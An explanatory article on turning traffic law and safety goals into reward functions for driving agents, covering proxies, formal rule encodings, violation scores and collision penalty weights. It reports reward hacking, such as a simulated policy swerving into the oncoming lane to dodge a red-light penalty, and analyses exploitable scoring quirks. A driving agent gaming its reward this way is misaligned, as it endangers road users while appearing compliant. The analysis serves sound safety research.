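# How traffic rules and safety goals are turned into reward functions for driving agents

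## What a driving agent is told to maximise

A driving agent is a program that controls a vehicle by taking in information about the road and choosing a steering angle and an acceleration many times a second. Some driving agents follow hand-written instructions. Others learn or plan by optimisation, in which a computer searches for the behaviour that scores highest on a numerical measure of good driving. Someone has to write that measure before the search can start, because traffic codes are written in prose and use words like "reasonable" and "prudent". Reward design for driving turns these laws, and their aim of reducing injuries, into numbers.

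A car taking a passenger across town should avoid hitting anyone, obey the law, arrive in a reasonable time and give a comfortable ride. A human driver needs no more instruction than that, but for an optimiser, someone must also specify how to trade these four goals off against each other. They must decide, for example, whether arriving two minutes earlier makes up for one hard stop, and how heavily to weigh rolling through a stop sign against either. Companies that run driverless taxis do not normally publish how they make these trade-offs, so most of the detailed knowledge about driving rewards comes from research systems, many of them in simulators.

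### From a drive to a number

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. A policy is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number, the reward, at each time step. The sum of the rewards over one whole drive is the return:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

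*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses close to the smallest reward function that still describes driving. It has three terms, none of which concerns traffic law. A simulated car gets +1 for coming within two metres of its target position, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for going off the road. A car that arrives without a penalty has a return of 1, while one that goes off the road once before arriving has a return of 0.25.

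Many learning methods also discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 37% of its value, and one a minute away keeps about 0.25%. Discounting makes learning easier, but it's an odd way to value reaching an address. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, leave it out when they compare drives. In their view, for a task with a definite end, discounting is part of the learning method and shouldn't be part of the definition of a good drive.

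The same policy can produce different drives because the lights, pedestrians and other cars vary. The policy is therefore trained to maximise the expected return, which is the average of G over all the drives it might produce, each weighted by its probability. If a policy arrives cleanly on 90% of trips and runs off the road once before arriving on the other 10%, its expected return under the three-term reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925.

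Driving agents with the same average reward can differ in ways that matter to passengers. Knox and colleagues imagine two taxis rewarded for progress, in proportion to the share of the route they cover. One always stops exactly halfway, and the other cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both have an expected score of 0.5, but the researchers say they would much rather have the taxi that cancels.

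Engineers who work on motion planning and control usually minimise a cost function instead of maximising a reward. A cost is a reward with the sign changed, so a cost of 3 for hard braking is a reward of −3. A flaw in a reward function is therefore also a flaw in the equivalent cost function. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) make the same point about the objective functions of driving systems that plan without reinforcement learning.

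### Traffic rules, safety goals and rewards

The reward that a driving agent maximises is only a number that somebody chose, whereas a traffic rule is a public norm about conduct, such as stopping at a red light, and a safety goal is a desired outcome. One safety goal, from a 2020 report to the European Commission by Bonnefon and colleagues, is that automated vehicles should at least not increase the physical harm that people suffer, compared with conventional driving. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) takes this goal as its starting point.

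In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu by self-play, a method in which the learning policy drives many of the simulated cars at once. Each car receives 0.25 for every waypoint it reaches along its route. Crossing the line at a red light subtracts C, whether the junction is empty or crowded. The researchers draw C at random between 0 and 1 for each car. Hitting another vehicle subtracts a similar random coefficient multiplied by (1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The random coefficients produce a mix of cautious and reckless drivers. For testing, the researchers set the coefficients to their maximum, so crossing at a red light cancels the reward from four waypoints, and a collision at 10 metres per second cancels the reward from eight.

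The reward has no term for stop signs. The map stores stop lines and give-way lines as a single type, and the researchers treated them all as give-way lines because give-way signs are far more common in Tartu. When they tested the policies in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, stop-sign violations were frequent. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car had to deal with. In another 24%, the car did stop for someone, but before or after the sign. Safety was obviously at risk only in the remaining 14%, where the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

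Obeying a traffic rule can be dangerous. A car that drives at exactly the posted limit in a downpour commits no speeding offence, and it incurs no penalty under a reward that penalises only speed above the limit. Reed and colleagues point out that a British court might still treat this as careless driving. The law covers such cases through a broad standard of "due care", which is much harder to write as a formula than a speed limit.

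Breaking a rule can also be the safe choice. If a car is halfway past a lorry and oncoming traffic is closer than it looked, exceeding the speed limit for a few seconds would get the car back into its lane. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked in a public consultation whether automated vehicles should ever exceed speed limits, and some respondents gave overtaking as a reason to allow it. Others replied that a vehicle should never start a manoeuvre that needs excess speed. That seems right as advice for planning an overtake, but it offers little help once the car is already in the oncoming lane.

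American law allows for some such cases. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the necessity defence, which can excuse a violation when serious harm is imminent, no reasonable lawful alternative exists and the harm avoided outweighs the harm caused. They find no comparable excuse for ordinary speeding, however many human drivers do it. A reward that simply adds up its terms can favour a violation in either situation. A large collision penalty will outweigh a small speeding penalty, as it should in the overtaking case, but enough saved time can also outweigh the speeding penalty.

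### Why designers use proxies

The true objective is what the people concerned want from the drive, whether or not anyone has written it down. The attributes Knox and colleagues list are progress to the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside the car, including pedestrians and the climate. Published reward functions cover less. Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms they found into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and report that many designs omit comfort and that fuel and other running costs rarely appear.

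The true objective also depends on the interests of many people, including passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and the residents of the street. A passenger late for a train won't weigh speed against noise the way a resident would. The right balance may also vary by region or by trip. Some designs let part of it vary. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) has one reward formula for passengers who ask for a fast ride, another for a comfortable ride and a third for a command to stop, but people outside the car get no such choice. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a reward function fits its stakeholders' interests and found none.

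Designers therefore use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the true objective. The Tartu reward represents discomfort as a small penalty for every time step in which the car accelerates, brakes or corners harder than 3 metres per second squared. This penalises much unpleasant driving, but not gentle braking that alarms a passenger because it starts later than she would have braked. For progress, many researchers have used speed or distance travelled, but Abouelazm and colleagues note that a car heading away from its destination also collects this reward.

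Other proxies are meant to make learning easier. Much of the value of a drive comes only at the end, if the car reaches its destination, and a policy early in training may never get that far. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which adds reward for behaviour they think leads to good outcomes. Sisask and colleagues reward driving near the centre of the lane. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists reward terms in use, including a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a car that stays parked would normally collect in full.

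Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. For example, the Tartu policy sometimes swung the car into the oncoming lane and went round the simulated red-light line without penalty, because the line spans only the lane that enters the junction. The term "reward hacking" remains in use, although Knox and colleagues reasonably object that it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function.

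### Where the number is used

During reinforcement learning, the policy drives, the reward function scores each step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to better-than-expected returns become more likely. One of the two Tartu policies trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving, in episodes of 20 to 40 seconds, in little more than a week on a single graphics processor. After training, the policy no longer needs the reward function, but it keeps the habits the rewards produced.

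A motion planner applies its cost function while the car is driving. It predicts what other road users will do, considers possible trajectories for roughly the next ten seconds, and selects the best one. D'Amato and colleagues explain that the selection criteria can be hard limits or costs to minimise. The car starts to follow the selected trajectory, and the planner repeats the calculation as the scene changes. If an engineer changes a weight in the cost function, the car can drive differently at once, without retraining.

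Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare driving systems, score each drive after it ends. CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route that the car completed with a factor that shrinks with each infraction. On one set of test routes, the two Tartu policies drove very differently but scored almost the same, 30 and 29 out of 100. The first completed 56% of each route on average, while the second completed 84% but committed more or worse infractions.

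A benchmark may measure a rule differently from the training reward. The Tartu simulator penalises a car that touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it crossed the line earlier. Of 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, about 84% involved cars already past the line, and the researchers suspect that this mismatch explains them. Some researchers avoid such mismatches by training directly on a benchmark's score.

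### Four ways to treat a rule

In all these uses a designer has to decide how a rule enters the calculation. For the rule against running a red light, there are four main options:

- Penalty: each violation subtracts points from the return, and a weight chosen by the designer sets how much progress would make up for it.
- Price: each violation subtracts a sum of money, such as a fine or an estimate of the harm, in the same currency as time and fuel.
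- Constraint: the agent may not run the light, however much time that would save.
- Ranked rule: the red-light rule has a place in an order of priority, a rulebook, so that avoiding a collision can come before it and saving time comes after.

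## Turning laws and safety goals into measurable scores

Whichever of these options a designer chooses, a computer has to work out from positions and speeds whether the car broke the rule, and usually by how much. A violation score measures how far a drive breaks one rule, with zero meaning full compliance. Traffic law seldom provides such a number, so designers have to add much of the detail themselves. For example, drivers know they must keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, but few could say what that distance is in metres.

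### From "safe distance" to a formula

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty behind many national traffic codes, requires drivers to leave enough room to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the treaty doesn't clearly define this distance. The safe distance depends on how hard each car can brake and how quickly the follower reacts, so anyone who codes the rule has to supply those figures.

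Rizaldi and Althoff made an early attempt in 2015, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*. They wanted a program to settle who was liable after a crash by checking each car's recorded behaviour against the treaty. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that both cars brake at the same moment and equally hard, though they acknowledge that in reality the second driver reacts after a delay. Under their assumption, two cars travelling at the same speed stay the same distance apart until they stop, so any gap above zero counts as safe.

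In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, coded a set of German motorway rules with more realistic assumptions. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected the relevant law from the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers.
2. They rewrote each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it.
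3. They defined predicates, which are statements about the traffic that are true or false at a given moment, such as "this vehicle is in the same lane".
4. They combined the predicates into formulas of temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time, such as "always" and "at some point in the last three seconds".

A single paragraph of the German regulations covers both the distance between vehicles and when a driver may brake, and the researchers split it into two rules. Their ordinary-language version of the distance rule requires a car to stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one or several of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and takes up the gap, the car has a set time from the start of the cut-in to restore it. They set this time to three seconds. In temporal logic, the rule becomes:

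G ( in_same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front_of(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] ( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P ¬cut_in(o, ego) ) ⇒ keeps_safe_distance(ego, o) )

Here "ego" is the automated car and "o" is any other vehicle. The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "not" and "if … then". G means "at every moment", O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the past three seconds", and P means "at the previous time step".

Everything between G and the arrow determines when the rule applies. The other vehicle must share a lane with the ego car, and its rear bumper must be ahead of the ego car's front bumper. The rule is suspended if the other vehicle began to cut in during the past three seconds. A vehicle is cutting in when it occupies more than one lane, including the ego car's, and is pointing towards that lane. The P in the formula marks the start of the manoeuvre, when the vehicle is cutting in but was not doing so just before.

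What counts as a breach depends on the last predicate. The ego car keeps a safe distance if the gap is larger than

d_safe = v² / (2b) − u² / (2B) + v·t

where v and b are the speed and maximum braking of the ego car, u and B are those of the vehicle ahead, and t is the reaction time. The formula takes the distance the ego car needs to stop, subtracts the distance the front vehicle needs, and adds the distance the ego car covers before it starts braking. Maierhofer and colleagues chose 10 metres per second squared for the ego car's braking, 10.5 for the front vehicle's and 0.3 seconds for the reaction. If both are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the safe distance is 20 − 19 + 6, or about 7 metres.

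The required gap is short, about a third of a second of travel, yet only 63% of more than 2,500 recorded vehicles maintained it. About 78% obeyed the speed limits, and 37% complied with every rule tested. The formula begins with "always", so a vehicle fails if it is too close for even a moment, although each recording lasts only several seconds. An agent trained only to imitate these drivers would probably learn to follow too closely.

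### What the translation adds and leaves out

Maierhofer and colleagues also had to define other words in the law numerically. They count a car as in congestion when at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are moving at 10 kilometres per hour or less, and braking as abrupt when it exceeds 2 metres per second squared. These values are sensible, but a court might choose different ones, and a car optimised against the formula will treat the formula's thresholds as exact.

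Formulas can leave out parts of the law. The Vienna Convention allows drivers to brake only for safety reasons and requires brake lights when they do. Rizaldi and Althoff found "safety reasons" too abstract to code, so their braking formula checks only the brake lights. The treaty also requires drivers to adapt their speed to visibility and road friction, but their speed formula includes only the posted limit. A car could therefore satisfy both formulas while driving at the limit in fog and braking for no reason.

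Exceptions to traffic rules can force the programmer to make legal decisions. In the treaty summary that Rizaldi and Althoff use, priority vehicles such as ambulances are exempt from every rule except the duty to avoid damage. Rizaldi and Althoff exempt these vehicles only from keeping to the rightmost lane. They argue that an ambulance excused from keeping its distance could hit the car in front and so violate that duty. This reading is reasonable, but it narrows an exemption that the treaty grants in general terms.

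Junctions need many more rules than motorways. In Germany in 2019, mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents, slightly more than the 16.1% caused by following too closely. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) codes German junction law by giving every approach a priority number. A car going straight on along a priority road gets a 5, a car facing no sign gets a 3, a car facing a give-way sign gets a 2 and a car facing a stop sign gets a 1. The car with the higher number goes first. This keeps the difference between stop and give-way signs that the Tartu simulator's map had lost.

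To make the problem manageable, the researchers left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and trains, ignored hand signals from police officers, and assumed a clear view across the junction. A policy could therefore follow every rule they included without ever having had to give way to a pedestrian.

Translating laws into formulas by hand is slow, whereas a language model can draft a formula from a statute in seconds. Checking the draft is harder, because a formula can be grammatical and still change the law. Suppose a draft of the distance rule left out the clause containing P. The exemption would then last for the whole cut-in plus three seconds, instead of three seconds from the start of the cut-in. If a car took ten seconds to drift across the line, the vehicle behind would be exempt for thirteen seconds. A syntax check wouldn't catch this mistake. Someone would have to run the formula on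 a slow cut-in and notice that the exemption lasted too long. An error rate for such translations is therefore informative only if it measures whether the formulas correctly distinguish legal from illegal driving in real traffic, including the rare cases the exceptions were written for.

### From true or false to a degree

A formula that is only true or false gives an optimiser little information about how to improve. A car 10 centimetres too close to the car in front and a car about to hit it both fail, and a small improvement by either doesn't change the result. Logical robustness solves this by replacing true and false with a number that is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails. The size of the number shows how far the situation is from the boundary between the two.

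Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, worked out the robustness of the distance rule piece by piece. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

- For a comparison, such as "the gap is at least 7 metres", robustness is the difference between the two sides. A gap of 5 metres gives −2.
- For "not A", it is the robustness of A with the sign changed.
- For "A and B", it is the lower of the two values, because both parts must hold.
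- For "A or B", it is the higher of the two.
- For "if A then B", which logicians treat as "not A, or B", it is the higher of minus A and B.
- For "always A", it is the lowest value that A reaches at any time.

When a rule applies to all the other vehicles, the calculation also takes the lowest value among them, so the score reflects the worst breach.

This works well for a speed limit. A car doing 50 kilometres per hour where the limit is 45 has a robustness of −5, which rises steadily as the car slows. With "if … then" rules, however, the definitions can give a car a better score for breaking the rule more badly. A simplified example is the rule "if a car is in front, keep at least 7 metres away". The robustness of "in front" is the gap itself. At a gap of 5 metres, the rule's robustness is the higher of −5 and −2, which is −2. At a gap of 1 metre, it is the higher of −1 and −6, which is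 −1.

The reason is that robustness measures the smallest change that would make the formula true. If the rear car were one metre further forward, the other car would no longer be in front and the rule would stop applying, but the two cars would have collided. When the gap is below half the safe distance, an optimiser that maximised robustness alone could therefore raise its score by closing the gap. The full rule has more conditions, and its score can never be worse than the distance to the nearest condition that would switch the rule off. Some of those conditions are measured in metres along the road, some in metres across it and some by the angle of the vehicle, so they also have to be rescaled before they can be compared.

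Gressenbuch and Althoff use robustness as an input to neural networks that predict which vehicles are about to break a rule, not as a reward. They report that this often works better than predicting the vehicles' paths and then checking them against the rule. The quirk probably matters less there, because the networks can also receive the value of each predicate separately. A reward designer can avoid the quirk by treating whether the rule applies as true or false, and then scoring only the shortfall, max(0, d_safe − gap). With a safe distance of 7 metres, the violation score is 2 at a gap of 5 metres and 6 at a gap of 1 metre.

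### When a breach is unavoidable

The choice of violation score matters most when the car can't comply. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed the approach in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. They treat no outcome as impossible or forbidden, because sometimes every available outcome is bad and the car still has to choose the least bad one. A score must therefore distinguish between breaches.

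A 45 km/h speed limit can be scored in four ways: whether the car exceeded it at any point in the drive, how long the car spent above it, the greatest excess at any moment (which is what robustness measures over a whole drive), and that excess multiplied by the time above the limit. Suppose a car is overtaking a lorry that is doing about 37 km/h, and oncoming traffic means it can't complete the pass at 45. It can finish in ten seconds at 50 km/h or in four seconds at 70. Both options break the limit, so the yes-or-no score rates them the same. Time above the limit favours 70 km/h, while the other two scores favour 50.

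| Violation score | Ten seconds at 50 km/h | Four seconds at 70 km/h | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| Seconds above the limit | 10 | 4 | 70 km/h |
| Seconds × greatest excess | 50 | 100 | 50 km/h |
| Greatest excess | 5 | 25 | 50 km/h |

With the yes-or-no score, the first moment of speeding incurs the whole penalty, so the car can then go at any speed for the rest of the drive without further penalty. Censi and colleagues say that this score is not very useful in practice. Counting the seconds spent speeding makes the car return to the limit, but encourages it to sprint past the lorry first. Multiplying that count by the greatest excess removes the incentive to sprint, but after a single second at 70, every later second at 46 counts as if the car were still doing 70. Adding up the excess moment by moment would avoid this.

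The same problem arises with collisions. If the score is a count of collisions, an unavoidable crash adds 1 whatever the car's speed, so the car gains nothing by braking. One crash at 15 metres per second also scores better than two light contacts at 2 metres per second. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 15 to 5 metres per second before an impact cuts the car's energy to a ninth. With this score, the car brakes as hard as it can even when it is certain to hit someone.

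Energy transfer is hard to measure outside a simulator, and it is only a proxy for injury, since the same blow may bruise an adult and kill a small child. Abouelazm and colleagues found that many published rewards use a fixed penalty for any collision, so a scrape in a car park incurs the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designs set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. Another makes the penalty proportional to v² + 0.5, where v is the car's own speed at impact. The car can measure its speed, and the 0.5 ensures that even the gentlest contact is penalized. But the formula gives the same penalty for hitting a wall and hitting a cyclist at the same speed.

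### Safety goals and near misses

A safety goal, such as causing no more harm than human drivers do, is harder to score than a rule because it concerns crashes, and a competent policy rarely crashes in practice drives. A collision penalty gives zero both to a drive in which the car always had plenty of room and to one in which it missed a cyclist by a hand's width. Designers therefore use surrogates, which are measurable signs of danger that occur much more often than crashes.

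The most common surrogate is time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their present speeds:

time-to-collision = gap / (speed of the rear car − speed of the front car)

A car closing a 20-metre gap to the car in front at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 2 seconds. If the rear car is no faster than the front car, the time-to-collision is infinite. In the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues describe, a penalty starts when the time-to-collision falls below a threshold. The penalty may be constant, or it may be the inverse of the time-to-collision, so that it doubles when the time halves. Time-to-collision is also a component of the PDM Score, a benchmark score that some researchers use as a training reward.

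Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from a different question: how much room would the rear car need if the front car suddenly braked as hard as it could? Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They assume the worst about the response time, during which the rear car may still be accelerating. The minimum distance is

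d_min = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it will then certainly manage, and B is the hardest braking of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

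Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. If the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 3 metres per second squared and brakes at 4, and the front car brakes at 8, the minimum distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. At the same speeds, the motorway rule of Maierhofer and colleagues required 7 metres, and the 2015 formula accepted any gap. Most of the difference between 7 and 43 metres comes from how hard each formula assumes the rear car will brake. All three formulas are versions of "a safe distance", and the treaty's wording does not determine which figures are right.

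Now suppose the gap is 5 metres. Both cars are going at the same speed, so the time-to-collision is infinite and a reward based on it does not penalise the rear car. By the RSS formula, the rear car is 38 metres too close. Suppose the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car brakes equally hard half a second later. During that half-second, the time-to-collision drops from infinity to one second, and the cars collide one second after that. An agent penalised only for low time-to-collision could therefore learn to tailgate, as long as it matched the speed of the car ahead.

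Time-to-collision can also penalise a car that meets the RSS distance requirement. Most drivers would see nothing wrong with creeping at 2 metres per second towards a stationary queue 3 metres ahead, but the time-to-collision is 1.5 seconds, which would trigger a penalty with a threshold of 2 seconds. With the same settings as before, RSS requires only 2.9 metres, so the car is just far enough away.

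Abouelazm and colleagues, following earlier research, prefer time-to-collision to following distance as a sign of danger, because a low time-to-collision means that someone must act at once, while a short gap may not be critical. This is true of immediate danger, but a 5-metre gap can also be dangerous because the car in front might brake, and time-to-collision ignores that possibility by assuming constant speeds. They recommend combining a continuous measure of risk with a separate penalty for collisions. A designer who wants to discourage tailgating would need to include following distance in the continuous measure, even if it already includes time-to-collision.

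The reviewers knew of no reinforcement-learning work that used RSS in its reward, but researchers have used it elsewhere to define danger. For example, *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) builds the RSS distance into formulas for the critical motorway scenarios of an international standard. In their junction paper, Maierhofer and colleagues object that the RSS rules have no legal basis because they don't come from any national law. This objection matters if the aim is to show that a car obeyed the law, but it matters less for a safety goal, where a surrogate is judged by how well it separates dangerous from safe driving.

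### Training a driving model on scored rules

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used rule scores directly as a training reward. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and text and produces driving commands. This one outputs throttle and steering, along with a written explanation. The researchers first trained a small model to copy an automated expert driver on about 20,000 images from CARLA, then improved it by reinforcement learning. The reward was based on three parts of the UK Highway Code: driving at a speed that suits the conditions, keeping a safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

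The researchers wrote the three rules by hand. A second vision-language model, which they did not train further, answers yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether the road is wet or someone is crossing. A logic program uses the answers to determine which rules apply and how strict they are. For following distance, it multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. Fog on an icy road therefore requires no more distance than the worse of the two would alone. The researchers give no error rate for the yes-or-no answers, so it's unclear how often the program made mistakes such as applying the dry-road distance to a wet road.

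During reinforcement learning, the driving model proposes four actions for each image. A simple model of vehicle motion projects each action a short time ahead. For each rule, the action scores +1 if it satisfies the rule, −1 if it breaks it, and 0 if the rule doesn't apply. The reward is the average score over the rules that apply, plus a small bonus for the share of those rules satisfied, minus the squared difference between the action and the expert's. The learning algorithm then makes an action more likely if its reward is above the average of the four.

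The researchers tested the model on about 3,600 images it had not seen. The best of three learning algorithms raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. The table gives more detail, listing each rule's average score over the images in which it applied. A score of +1 means that the model always complied with the rule, and −1 means that it never did.

| Rule | After copying the expert | After reinforcement learning |
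|---|---|---|
| Speed for the conditions | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model's overall pass rate was 92.9%, even though it never gave way when it should have. The speed score also hid a failure on icy roads, where the model complied only 43.6% of the time, despite complying in almost all other conditions. The researchers attribute this to the expert's own driving. Reinforcement learning raised compliance on icy roads to 100%.

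Averaging causes a similar problem inside the reward. If giving way is the only rule that applies, yielding scores 2.05 points more than not yielding. If the car also satisfies two other rules, one on following another vehicle and one on keeping its speed, the difference falls to about 0.68. Yielding to a pedestrian on the crossing then counts for a third as much, and a model that fails to yield still receives a positive rule score of about 0.37. Taking the minimum across all rules, like the "and" of logical robustness, would avoid this dilution, but it would ignore improvements on every rule except the worst.

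The three-valued score also discards the size of a breach. This may help explain why following distance improved so little, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of controlling a gap that depends on other vehicles. If a car is already 10 metres too close, none of the four proposed actions is likely to restore the gap within a short projection. All four then score −1, and because the algorithm learns from differences between the scores, it learns nothing from this rule. A score based on the shortfall in metres would at least favour the action that widened the gap most.

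The perfect score for giving way also needs careful interpretation, because the rule counts as satisfied if the car starts to slow down, whether or not it would stop in time. All three rules favour slower driving and the reward has no term for reaching the destination, so only the comparison with the expert discourages the car from crawling. The best version of the model braked in 38.7% of its decisions when driving straight, compared with about 30% for the versions trained with the other two algorithms.

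The researchers also retrained the model with one rule at a time left out of the reward. Without the give-way rule, give-way violations rose from 0% to 6.1%, which they take as evidence that the rule taught the model to yield. The paper doesn't specify what the 6.1% is a share of. If it is a share of the cases in which the car should have yielded, the result suggests the opposite, because the model went from never yielding to nearly always yielding during training without any reward for it. If it is a share of all images, the model could have failed to yield in most of the cases where it should have. The figures for following distance suggest a share of all images, since a score of 0.80 corresponds to violations in about 10% of the relevant cases, while this comparison lists 5.9%. Either way, the effect of each rule is hard to isolate, because leaving out either of the other two rules also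 raised give-way violations, to 5.4% and 4.4%.

All of these tests used recorded images. The model never drove a simulated car through traffic, so the results cover its individual decisions and don't show whether it would complete a route or avoid a crash.

### How few rules reach the reward

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that published driving rewards covered only basic traffic rules: staying in the lane, keeping to the speed limit, leaving a minimum gap, respecting right of way and turning from the correct lane. The last two appeared only in particular scenarios. The reviewers found no mechanism for complying with several laws at once or for relaxing a rule when circumstances justify it, and no design that adjusted the reward to the driving context.

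Later work has filled only some of these gaps. The reward of Dagda and colleagues adjusts the required speed and distance for rain or poor visibility, but it covers just three rules and doesn't let a more important rule override another. The 2026 Tartu reward included red lights but not stop signs. Formal versions of many more rules already exist. Maierhofer and colleagues formalized nine motorway rules, several with written exceptions, but they did so to check recorded drives, which requires only a separate verdict on each rule. Combining those nine rules into a single reward would also require deciding how much each breach counts relative to the others and to reaching the destination.

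## Weighted penalties and the crash risk they accept

Most designers settle how much each breach counts by giving every violation score a penalty weight and adding the terms together. In its simplest form, the reward for one time step is

R = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collision − w₃ × rule violations − w₄ × discomfort

where each w is a positive number that the designer chooses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MTA-RL*, trained a policy in CARLA on a longer reward of this kind, with six parts:

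- Lane position: up to 1.2 points per step for driving in the centre of the lane and parallel to it.
- Speed: up to 0.65 per step for matching a desired speed, with a deduction above the maximum.
- Smoothness: deductions for sudden changes in steering or heading.
- Progress: 0.4 for each waypoint, and −0.4 for each step in which the car stands still for no reason.
- Rules: a deduction of up to 1.8 per step for approaching a red light, stop sign or pedestrian too fast, and a bonus of up to 1.5 per step for standing still just before it.
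- Events: +100 for arriving, −100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian or for running a red light or stop sign, and −50 for hitting anything else, leaving the lane or making no progress for 50 steps.

When a reward function adds its terms into one sum, their relative weights determine how much of one term offsets another. In this reward, running a red light at an empty intersection carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian, and the reward for one arrival offsets either penalty.

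### From a penalty weight to a crash rate

The collision weight also fixes how often a car may crash before the reward rates it below a car that never leaves its parking space. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, in proportion to the distance covered. A completed trip then has a return of 100, a trip that ends in a crash halfway has a return of 50 − C, where C is the collision penalty, and a parked car has a return of 0. If the car completes n trips for every crash, driving and parking are equally good when

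100n + (50 − C) = 0, which gives n = (C − 50) / 100

With a crash penalty of C = 1,000, the break-even point is n = 9.5 completed trips per crash. The car covers 95 km on those trips and 5 km on the trip that ends in the crash, so driving and staying parked score equally at one crash per 100 km. If the car crashes less often than that, even once every 101 km, driving scores higher.

The distance per crash is 10n + 5 kilometres, which equals C/10, the collision penalty divided by the points earned per kilometre. To move the indifference point to one crash per million kilometres, C has to be 10 million, or 100,000 times the reward for a completed trip. A designer who picks a penalty of 1,000 because it looks large next to the trip reward of 100 has accepted a crash every 100 km, even if she didn't intend to.

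The same weights apply to single manoeuvres. Suppose the designer adds one point for every minute saved. With C = 1,000, a crash halfway through the trip lowers the return by 1,050 points, because the car also loses the 50 points for the remaining distance. A manoeuvre that saves a minute therefore raises the expected return if it adds less than about a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing.

An indifference point doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash. Where careful driving adds little time, the car may crash far less often than the indifference point would allow, because every crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the trip. The collision weight matters most when safety and progress conflict, such as when pulling into a small gap in traffic would save time but risk a collision.

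### What published rewards accept

Knox and colleagues ran this test on published rewards in a survey that first appeared in 2021 and was published in a journal in 2023. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely, writing to the authors for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that crashes halfway with one that stays parked, and seven of those nine rewards scored the crash higher. In the example above, the crash scores higher whenever C is below 50.

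Two rewards did rank the crash below parking, but their indifference points were still very lenient. For comparison, the researchers estimated how far a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels per police-reported collision, using the figure for that age group and assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would rate driving above parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, which nobody would expect to meet road-safety standards, but the rest were about ordinary driving.

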